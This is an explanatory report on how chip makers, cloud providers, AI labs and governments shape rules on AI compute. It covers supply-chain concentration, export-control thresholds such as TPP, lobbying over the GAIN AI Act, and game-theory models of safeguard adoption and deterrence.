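# How chip makers, AI labs and governments coordinate rules on AI compute

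## AI compute and the companies and states that control it

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems, and the chips that supply it. The most capable systems need very large numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies design, make or rent out. Those companies are based mainly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and China, so a few governments can set the terms on which the chips are sold or rented. Since September 2026, US official texts have used "super intelligence" where other governments and the research literature use "AI".

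*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI development, all of which require skilled people. Governments that want to influence AI often start with chips because chips have to be manufactured and shipped, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate.

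### Why a large model needs so many chips

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this over an enormous amount of text. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second, which is easily confused with it, measures the speed of a chip.

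Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the world's stock of compute. The chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without using a shortcut that skips zeros. At that speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), the total above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Ten thousand H100s would need 12 days at full speed, but chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. If they averaged 40 percent of full speed, the run would take about a month. Training compute for the most advanced systems doubles about every six months, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

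Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute, because the chips must pass every request through the model's weights. One answer takes little compute, but OpenAI serves around one billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and R&D, and that R&D took a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule based only on the size of a single training run therefore covers a small part of what an AI lab does with its chips.

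For the chips themselves, US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. For the H100:

989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800.

The formula includes bit length because a chip can do more short operations per second than long ones. Cutting the length from 16 bits to 8 usually about doubles the speed, so the product hardly changes, and a chip maker cannot lower its score by quoting the speed in another number format. TPP suits a rule on sales because an official can calculate it from the specification before the chip is used, whereas total FLOP can be counted only after someone has run the chips.

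Most estimates of who holds how much AI compute use a third unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI converts every chip into this unit by comparing peak 8-bit speeds, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. These peak speeds are theoretical, and real performance varies with the task.

### From the lithography machine to the AI lab

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Ansari notes that export controls cover ASML's machines as well as chips.

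Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and one Chinese company, Huawei, designed the large majority of the world's AI compute. Nvidia is still the best known of these designers, but Google also has a large share. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns around 25 percent of all compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of this consists of Google's own chips, called TPUs. By that estimate, Google both designed and owns roughly a fifth of the world's AI compute. Demand for memory also suggests that Google is a major chip designer. An analyst at KB Securities, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*, expects Nvidia to account for 38 percent of demand for high-bandwidth memory in 2027, Google for 37 percent and AMD for 13 percent. This is only one forecast, and memory demand is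 an indirect measure of chip output.

Designers such as Nvidia, which own no factories for this work, send their designs to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips for others. This is the most concentrated stage of the supply chain. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC, of Taiwan, 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and SMIC of China 5.4 percent. These shares cover all chips, including those for phones and laptops, and probably understate TSMC's share of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* traces the processors of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to TSMC's advanced production lines. TSMC also depends on these customers. High-performance computing, a category broader than AI, brought in 68 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according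 to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit right beside the processor and are fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies share the market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix at 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 percent and Micron, the American supplier, at 18 percent. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* that the bank Bernstein has since estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of sales against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. This is a large change for the two companies but close to none for governments, because both companies are South Korean and their joint share rose from 79 to 83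 percent in the year to the second quarter.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging process mounts processors and memory together on a single base, and it has been in short supply for several years. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Investors' estimates reported by TrendForce (2026) have it reaching 120,000 to 140,000 during 2026, with another 50,000 to 60,000 from outside packaging companies. The same estimates still showed a gap of around 20 percent between supply and demand in June. Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity for 2026, according to a DigiTimes report cited in Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Samsung has also effectively sold its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2027. Private contracts therefore already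 ration AI chips, even without government rules.

Server assemblers come next, including Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States. They matter to rule-makers because a chip maker's sales records may not show which company will run the chips. A chip maker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that this customer can be an assembler.

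Most finished servers go to a few American companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also the three largest cloud providers, which own data centers and rent out compute. Meta has no cloud business and rents extra capacity from Google and from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud provider that specializes in AI chips. Microsoft also rents compute from such specialists and rents some of it to its own customers.

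The AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are at the end of the chain. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest users and lists the owners of the chips they use.

| AI lab | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
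| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, so these labs used perhaps two fifths of it. Epoch AI likewise concludes that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere. Some of the rest is used to pick advertisements and rank search results. Any rule that applies to every AI chip will mostly affect these other users.

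### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and at several universities and policy institutes, give four reasons why governments can regulate AI more effectively through compute than through data or algorithms. Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in data centers that use a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical object. It is also quantifiable, and a few companies dominate several steps of its supply chain. Ansari, writing two years later, keeps the first three reasons but treats the concentration of the supply chain as an advantage that is disappearing.

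The biggest users of AI compute are still hard to hide because they draw so much power. OpenAI reports that its data centers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, as much as roughly 1.5 million American homes. Finding out what the machines are doing is harder. A power meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study that measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. It is harder still when developers spread one training run over several cloud providers.

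Access to AI compute is hard to deny completely, because a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. Two of the three largest users in the table own very little of the hardware they use. Export controls also depend on officials being able to tell whether a chip has stayed with its buyer or passed through a third country, and whether a barred company has pooled many weaker chips to replace a few strong ones. Ansari observes that the controls provide no means of checking either.

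The two works contradict each other on whether compute is easy to quantify. Sastry and colleagues write that computational power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". Measuring and reporting are manageable, but Ansari's review of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom found that all three rely on figures developers report about themselves, with no independent technical check. Compute is also a less reliable guide to a model's ability than it was, because better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same number of FLOP each year. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of their proposal.

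The market figures for 2026 show less change in concentration than Ansari's argument suggests, although that is where one would expect the most. Chip design and packaging have become less concentrated. Google now rivals Nvidia in design on some measures, and outside companies may supply about 30 percent of the combined packaging capacity. Fabrication has not become less concentrated. TSMC's revenue grew 12.1 percent in the second quarter, slightly faster than that of the ten largest foundries together. SMIC's grew 20 percent, but TrendForce attributes this to consumer electronics and to the supporting chips around AI processors. The closing window depends on how soon China could build a full supply chain of its own, and market shares are weak evidence of that because they measure sales.

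### What a shared rule can cover

Rules shared by several companies or governments can set who may buy AI chips, where the chips may be located, who may rent them, and what their owners and users must report. Each type of rule applies to a different part of the supply chain.

Rules on buying AI chips apply to chip makers and assemblers, and governments mostly implement them through export licenses. Rules on where chips are located apply to the data center's owner, often an American company building abroad. Public information on chip locations is limited, since Epoch AI's map of large data centers covers only a minority of the estimated stock of chips. Rules on renting compute apply to cloud providers. Reporting duties can fall on cloud providers or AI labs, and often begin once a training run passes a set amount of compute.

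Whether a rule covers buying or renting chips affects which companies it applies to directly. Anthropic owned almost none of its chips at the end of 2025, although it planned to buy TPUs in 2026, so a rule on buying would have affected it only through Amazon and Google, while a rule on renting would have applied to it directly. Similarly, a Chinese company that may not import a chip can lease time on one in another country if the government that regulates sales doesn't also regulate rentals. A government that regulates both still needs the cooperation of the country where the data center is located.

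## What each party gains and loses from common rules

A common rule on AI compute moves sales, costs and risks from some companies and countries to others. Earnings statements give a fair idea of the money involved. Lobbying disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on but rarely the outcome it wanted, so that has to come from what the company told reporters and lawmakers.

### Chip makers and foundries

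Nvidia earns little from China directly. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). About 2 percent of this, or $2.4 billion, came from licensed sales of older Hopper chips to China (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). Nvidia has since ended those shipments, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

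Permission to sell only weak chips to China has been worth little to Nvidia. TrendForce reports that the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with US limits, brought in just $50 million in the quarter to October 2025. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for the missing orders. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that Chinese buyers would not accept degraded chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He wanted to offer them the most competitive chips Nvidia could.

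Sales to other Asian countries probably matter more to Nvidia. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Nvidia warned in July 2026 that a US proposal to restrict shipments to Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rent compute, could have "a material impact on our business". Nvidia lobbied against the rule, according to The Tech Portal, but the Commerce Department issued it in mid-November.

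Foundries have less to lose from a rule on who may buy finished chips. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell chips barred from China to other buyers, and foundries will still make them. Nvidia also bears much of the risk for its suppliers. Its commitments to buy supplies and capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, so a rule that suddenly cut demand would hurt Nvidia before it hurt the companies that make its chips and memory. A rule on chipmaking equipment would affect foundries much more directly, particularly Chinese ones.

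### Cloud providers and AI labs

American cloud providers want a secure supply of chips and the freedom to install them abroad. They can gain from strict rules that treat them as trusted operators. According to press reports before its release, the November 2026 rule would exempt US-operated data centers in the listed countries if they block users from embargoed countries such as China. Data centers run by non-US companies would need licenses and would have to disclose who receives the compute and for what purpose. These security requirements would also put local competitors of Amazon and Microsoft at a commercial disadvantage.

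AI labs want plenty of compute for themselves and have an interest in their rivals getting less. Anthropic has been the most active of the independent labs on this subject. It lobbied on export controls in 2025 and again in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One (2026), a group that tracks money in politics, reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying that quarter, compared with $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. These totals cover every subject, so they show each company's overall lobbying effort but not its effort on any one bill.

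### Governments

The US government wants to keep the best chips from China, but it also wants the rest of the world to build on American technology, and these aims conflict. Most members of Congress who speak on the subject stress the first aim. In 2025 the White House leaned towards the second. David Sacks, its AI adviser, proposed to test each export control by asking "does this help the American tech stack dominate the world?", as quoted in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The government also acquired a financial interest in chip sales to China that August, when the White House announced that it would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

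China's companies and its government have somewhat different interests. The companies want compute now, and Chinese AI developers tried to reserve capacity at overseas data centers before the November 2026 rule arrived. The government also has an interest in a domestic chip industry, which gains customers whenever American chips are banned or weakened. A rule that stops at the border therefore hurts Chinese AI labs more than Huawei, which may even profit from it.

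Countries that host data centers want investment and access to compute that few of them could build alone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud regions (clusters of data centers that a cloud provider opens to customers). Thirty of those countries had regions with GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and all other countries combined had 52. The November rule requires licenses for re-exporting advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so these countries may lose projects because of what a tenant does with the chips.

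Allies with chip equipment makers lose exports under common rules. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports that ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Match Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would have US officials negotiate equipment controls with allies and then extend American controls to foreign companies. Lawmakers softened one clause so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from servicing them. The bill would therefore leave the Netherlands and Japan to either agree on a rule or have the US impose one.

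### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

In 2025 a bill on chip exports set Nvidia against some of its largest customers. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have given US buyers the first chance at AI chips that a company wanted to sell to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Senators filed an early version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, September 2, 2025). Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a fuller version in November (U.S. Senate, *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, 2025).

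Under the November text, a chip maker that wanted an export license would have had to announce the planned sale publicly and give US buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. A US buyer who asked for all or some of them would have had preference, provided it took material steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. The chip maker would also have had to certify that

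- it had no backlog of US orders for the chip, or for a comparable chip that used similar production capacity
- it could not reasonably foresee the export causing such a backlog, or a cut in capacity for US buyers, within 12 months
- the foreign buyer was not getting a better price or better terms.

The Commerce Department would have had to refuse any license application without this certificate. The bill covered data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's score. It also covered weaker chips with fast memory, and CSIS complained that the bill would apply to products Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

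The backlog clause was much stricter than the right of first refusal, because a backlog would have blocked a sale, not just delayed it by a few weeks and perhaps redirected it. Since comparable chips counted too, a queue for Nvidia's newest product could have stopped exports of an older one. On November 19, 2025, Nvidia (2025) quoted Huang in its results as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out". The bill's definition of a backlog required a documented order that the seller could not fill within normal lead times. The quote doesn't prove that Nvidia had such an order, but Nvidia probably could not have signed the certificate that month.

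Cloud providers would have gained from a different clause, which let a "trusted United States person" ship chips to its own data centers in any country outside the embargoed group without the usual licenses. To qualify, a company would have had to meet security standards, keep at least half of its total processing performance in the United States, and limit ownership by entities from embargoed countries to 10 percent. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, would also have benefited because the certification duty did not apply to chips that a company designed and made exclusively for internal use.

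Microsoft publicly supported the bill to curb Nvidia's chip exports to China, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* (Ammon News, relaying a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report). Anthropic also supported the bill, while Meta and Google took no position. *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (investingLive, 2025) reports that all three supporters liked the bill's exemption for trusted companies.

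The exemption may have mattered more to the two cloud providers than priority in buying chips. Two weeks earlier, Amazon's chief executive had said that power was perhaps the bottleneck, and Microsoft's chief financial officer had said that her company had been short of space or power, not really chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) cites both statements in arguing against the bill. (Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which argued against their position here.) Anthropic, which rented nearly all its chips, could expect its cloud providers to get more chips and its Chinese rivals to get fewer.

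Supporters of the bill outside the industry pointed to the chip shortage. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use, Gizmodo reports. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and dismissed the thinking behind the bill as "doomer science fiction". Brookings objected that a foreign buyer who knows an American company can take over the deal at the last minute will offer less or go to a seller not bound by such a rule.

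The shortage argument looks stronger now than it did to the bill's critics. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, saw no constraint on chip supply. By August 2026 Kress was telling investors that customer demand would double in the next year and that supply would limit Nvidia's sales, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia forecasts 70% sales growth fuelled by relentless AI boom* (2026). The shortage also weakens the claim that the bill would have cost Nvidia much revenue, since other buyers were waiting. The more serious objection is that Chinese developers who get used to Huawei's chips may not switch back later, and that Huawei may start to export.

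The White House sided with Nvidia early. In September, Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate still passed its defense bill with the GAIN AI text on October 9. The House version had no such provision, so the negotiators merging the two bills had to decide whether to keep it. White House officials asked members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025).

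On December 3, Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Donald Trump and Republican senators in Washington. He told reporters that he supported export controls but that the GAIN AI Act was "even more detrimental to the United States than the AI Diffusion Act" (TechRadar, *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*). He was referring to a Biden administration rule of January 2025 that would have limited chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew that rule before it took effect. Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill that week. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes this as a defeat for Microsoft and Amazon.

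Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who led the bill, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. That is close to Nvidia's total federal lobbying spending for 2025, which *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts at $4.9 million, seven times the 2024 figure. Amazon's total that year was $17.9 million and Microsoft's was $9.4 million. Nvidia made about $5 million in profit every 20 minutes in the autumn of 2025. White House support probably helped it more than the lobbying money did.

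That support mattered less a year later, when Banks returned with the AI Overwatch Act amid an investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had smuggled chips to China. The act would block sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation or better to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The ban would apply whether or not Americans wanted the chips, so chip makers could not avoid it by filling US orders first. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the new defense bill, along with the Match Act and a bill on tracking chips, but Congress had not yet passed the package. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to US companies. Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act detrimental, and Huang said he did not recall the comment.

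### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia also finances the AI labs that buy its chips, which changes what it wants from rules on those labs. Kress said in August 2026 that Nvidia had invested or committed nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Brushes Off 'Circular Financing' Fears After Massive Sales Beat*. UA.News' *Nvidia's private-company stakes rise to $65.5 billion* reports that Nvidia's stakes in private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were worth $65.5 billion that autumn, up from $22 billion in January. Kress expected the labs Nvidia finances to provide about a quarter of its business in the following year.

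Much of the money Nvidia invests comes back as orders for its chips. When Nvidia announced a plan in September 2025 to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, NewStreet Research estimated that OpenAI would spend $35 billion on Nvidia chips for every $10 billion it received. *How Nvidia is Backstopping America's AI Boom*, in the Hindustan Times, says this amounts to a discount for OpenAI. Critics call it circular financing because Nvidia props up demand for its own products. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, rejects the criticism and says the risk is limited.

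ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) describes Nvidia's largest guarantee, which supports a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Nine buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity will, with some exceptions, contain only Nvidia's infrastructure. Nvidia guarantees payments if its partners default. Each part of the guarantee starts when a building is ready, beginning in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029. Nvidia's exposure can reach $105 billion and then falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia had paid nothing on its guarantees by November 2026.

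A rule that slowed training at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore reduce Nvidia's chip sales, lower the value of its shares in the labs and make a default in Ohio more likely. Fortune (2026) quotes Kress as calling Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable", meaning that another customer could use the chips if one partner changed its plans. That would limit some of these losses if a single lab got into trouble, but a common rule would affect all the large labs at once.

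The same investments bring Nvidia's interests somewhat closer to those of its opponents on export controls. Nvidia profits when a US lab it partly owns beats a Chinese competitor, so a chip that goes to OpenAI is worth more to it than the same chip sold at the same price in China. This effect is probably small compared with chip sales, because all of Nvidia's commitments to frontier labs total less than one quarter's profit. There is also little sign that the investments changed Anthropic's interests, since Anthropic was still lobbying on export controls in 2026, after it had agreed to run its models on Nvidia's systems.

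### When two chip makers would adopt a costly safeguard

Suppose two chip makers must each decide whether to add a safeguard, such as software that reports a chip's location. The safeguard costs money and may put off some customers, but if both companies add it, they keep governments' trust and avoid harsher controls. The payoffs below are invented profit figures, with chip maker A's listed first.

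| | B adopts | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 3, 3 | −2, 1 |
| **A holds out** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 1 by holding out, so A adopts. The same is true for B, and joint adoption is stable because neither company can do better by leaving it. But if B holds out, A gets −2 by adopting and 0 by holding out, so A holds out too. Joint refusal is therefore also stable, although it leaves both companies worse off. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Which outcome the companies reach depends on what each expects. If A thinks B will adopt with probability *p*, adopting pays when

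3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > *p*, which means *p* > ½.

A public commitment or an industry standard can be enough to raise *p* above one half.

If a lone holdout earns 4 instead of 1, perhaps because it wins the customers who dislike the safeguard, each company does better by holding out whatever the other does. It earns 4 rather than 3 if the other adopts the safeguard, and 0 rather than −2 if the other doesn't. Both therefore hold out and earn 0, when each could have earned 3 if both had adopted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it. How much a holdout earns depends on the market. While chips are sold out, a holdout has few spare chips to sell to a competitor's customers, so voluntary adoption should be easier during a shortage than after it.

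A mandate changes the payoffs by penalizing refusal. Suppose a company that refuses expects to lose *F* in penalties. Refusing while the other company adopts then yields 4 − *F*, which is less than the 3 from joint adoption once *F* is above 1, so joint adoption becomes stable. Joint refusal also remains stable until *F* passes 2, after which adopting is better whatever the other company does. In the assurance game, joint adoption is stable without a penalty, and a mandate only has to remove the fear of being the sole adopter. An *F* of 1 lowers how confident a company must be that the other will adopt from one half to one quarter.

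The threat of a mandate can have a similar effect. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking software, as Congress was preparing to make such tracking mandatory.

All this assumes that the mandate binds both companies. If A is Nvidia and B is Huawei, a US law forces only A to adopt, and A gets −2, its worst result. Sacks made this argument when he called bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei". The argument holds only to the extent that Huawei can supply the customers Nvidia loses.

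### How likely detection has to be

The expected penalty *F* depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company gains *G* from a breach that nobody detects and suffers a net loss *L* if the authorities catch it. With detection probability *p*, the breach has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This is negative, and the company has no reason to cheat, when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 100 and *L* = 400, the threshold is 100/500, or 20 percent. The authorities must catch a third of breaches if the loss falls to 200, but only a ninth if it rises to 800. The formula assumes that a company caught cheating forfeits the gain. If it instead keeps the 100 and pays a penalty of 400, the threshold is 100/400, or 25 percent.

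Deterring an established company takes a much lower chance of detection than deterring a smuggler, because the company has more to lose. A breach might be worth $2.4 billion to a company of Nvidia's size, as much as Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in one quarter. If detection cost the company one quarter's profit, $65.3 billion, a detection probability of about 3.5 percent would deter it. A shell company that exists for one deal has almost nothing to lose. US prosecutors described a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If the smugglers' profit was a quarter of that, which is only a guess, a 20 percent chance of detection would deter them only if they stood to lose $160 million, the full value of the chips.

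Governments have good reason to make chip makers answer for their customers, because chip makers have the most to lose. But a chip maker may not know about a breach. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that "knowing our customers' customers is harder to do" and that no company could stop smuggling alone, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. Unless a chip maker can reasonably find out where its chips are, a heavy penalty would punish it even when it had acted in good faith.

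The model also treats deterrence as a calculation about money. A government that wants compute for its military may put a very high value on *G*, and no court can fine it. For a state, *L* would mostly be the loss of an agreement's benefits.

### One multilateral standard or many national ones

Chip makers are often assumed to prefer one multilateral standard to many national ones because it would be cheaper to comply with, but Huang's comments on AI laws are only weak evidence of this. In December 2025 he told members of Congress that different rules in different US states would hold back progress, Tom's Hardware reports. He was arguing for one federal AI law, which is different from wanting a multilateral rule on chip sales.

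Nvidia's record on exports suggests that it does not favor common rules. The Biden administration's diffusion rule was the closest thing to a single worldwide system for chip sales, although the United States wrote it alone, and Huang used it as his example of a harmful policy. Sellers can also benefit from a patchwork of rules. Until November 2026, Nvidia could sell to Southeast Asian data centers that rented compute to Chinese companies, and it lobbied to keep that market open. Nvidia's first-quarter lobbying report (Nvidia, 2026) lists US bills and export regulations but no international agreement. That is weak evidence, since American lobbying reports mostly concern American law.

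A chip maker's preference seems to depend on how strict the standard is and whom it covers. In the first game, a company has reason to prefer a common standard because it avoids being the sole adopter. But this holds only if the standard covers the competitors that would otherwise take its customers. For Nvidia, that increasingly means Huawei, which an agreement limited to the United States and its allies would not bind. The Match Act would instead restrict the equipment makers ASML and Tokyo Electron, and its supporters expect it to hold back the Chinese chips that compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia could gain from such a rule, while the equipment makers would lose sales.

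## Export licenses as bargains between governments and chip makers

An export license is government permission, usually with conditions, to send a controlled item to a named buyer or country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licenses for AI chips. BIS and a few chip makers have repeatedly renegotiated the terms since 2022, sometimes through formal comments on a rule and sometimes through talks between a chief executive and the president.

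### From classification to audit

An exporter first classifies its chip using a government list that gives each controlled product a number. Whether a chip falls under 3A090, the number for advanced AI chips, depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). The exporter then checks which review policy the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to the destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless it finds a problem. Under case-by-case review, it presumes neither outcome. BIS's October 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and for companies headquartered in those countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

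The exporter applies online and names the buyer, the end user and the quantity. A 1995 executive order gives BIS nine days to send the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which then have 30 days to respond. Disagreements go through a series of committees and can reach the president. The process should take no more than 90 days.

An export license can limit how many chips a company exports, who uses them and what they are used for. The exporter must keep its records for five years so that BIS can audit them. BIS depends heavily on what exporters report about their customers, because most of the relevant evidence is abroad.

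BIS can also write to a company to require a license for a particular product, whatever its TPP. The chip controls began this way. Nvidia and AMD received such notices in late August 2022, about six weeks before the general rule, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

### Chips designed to fit the limits

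The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the general rule of October 7, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. A chip needed a license for China if it reached both 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, so Nvidia slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result to China as the A800. It then slowed the H100's links to make the H800, which was still legal to sell there without a license even though its TPP was more than three times the limit. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

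BIS closed this gap in October 2023, after it learned that such chips were nearly as good for training as the ones it had controlled. It dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Density catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A data center chip now fell into the top class with a TPP of 4,800, or with a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92. Export Compliance Daily gives two ways into a lower class:

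- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the first test's threshold of 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, below the second test's threshold of 3.2. The rule did not limit memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which made it useful for running trained models.

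| Chip | TPP | Why Nvidia could sell it to China | What ended or interrupted sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | Links below 600 GB per second | October 2023 rule |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Links below 600 GB per second | October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | TPP and density just below the 2023 limits | US license demand in April 2025, then Chinese opposition |
| H200 | about 15,800 | January 2026 rule, with a license | Chinese import limits, then Nvidia's halt in November 2026 |

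Companies had some influence on these limits. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and reported that it had worked extensively on the new thresholds with its technical advisory committees, through which industry advises it. It resisted requests for long notice periods, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

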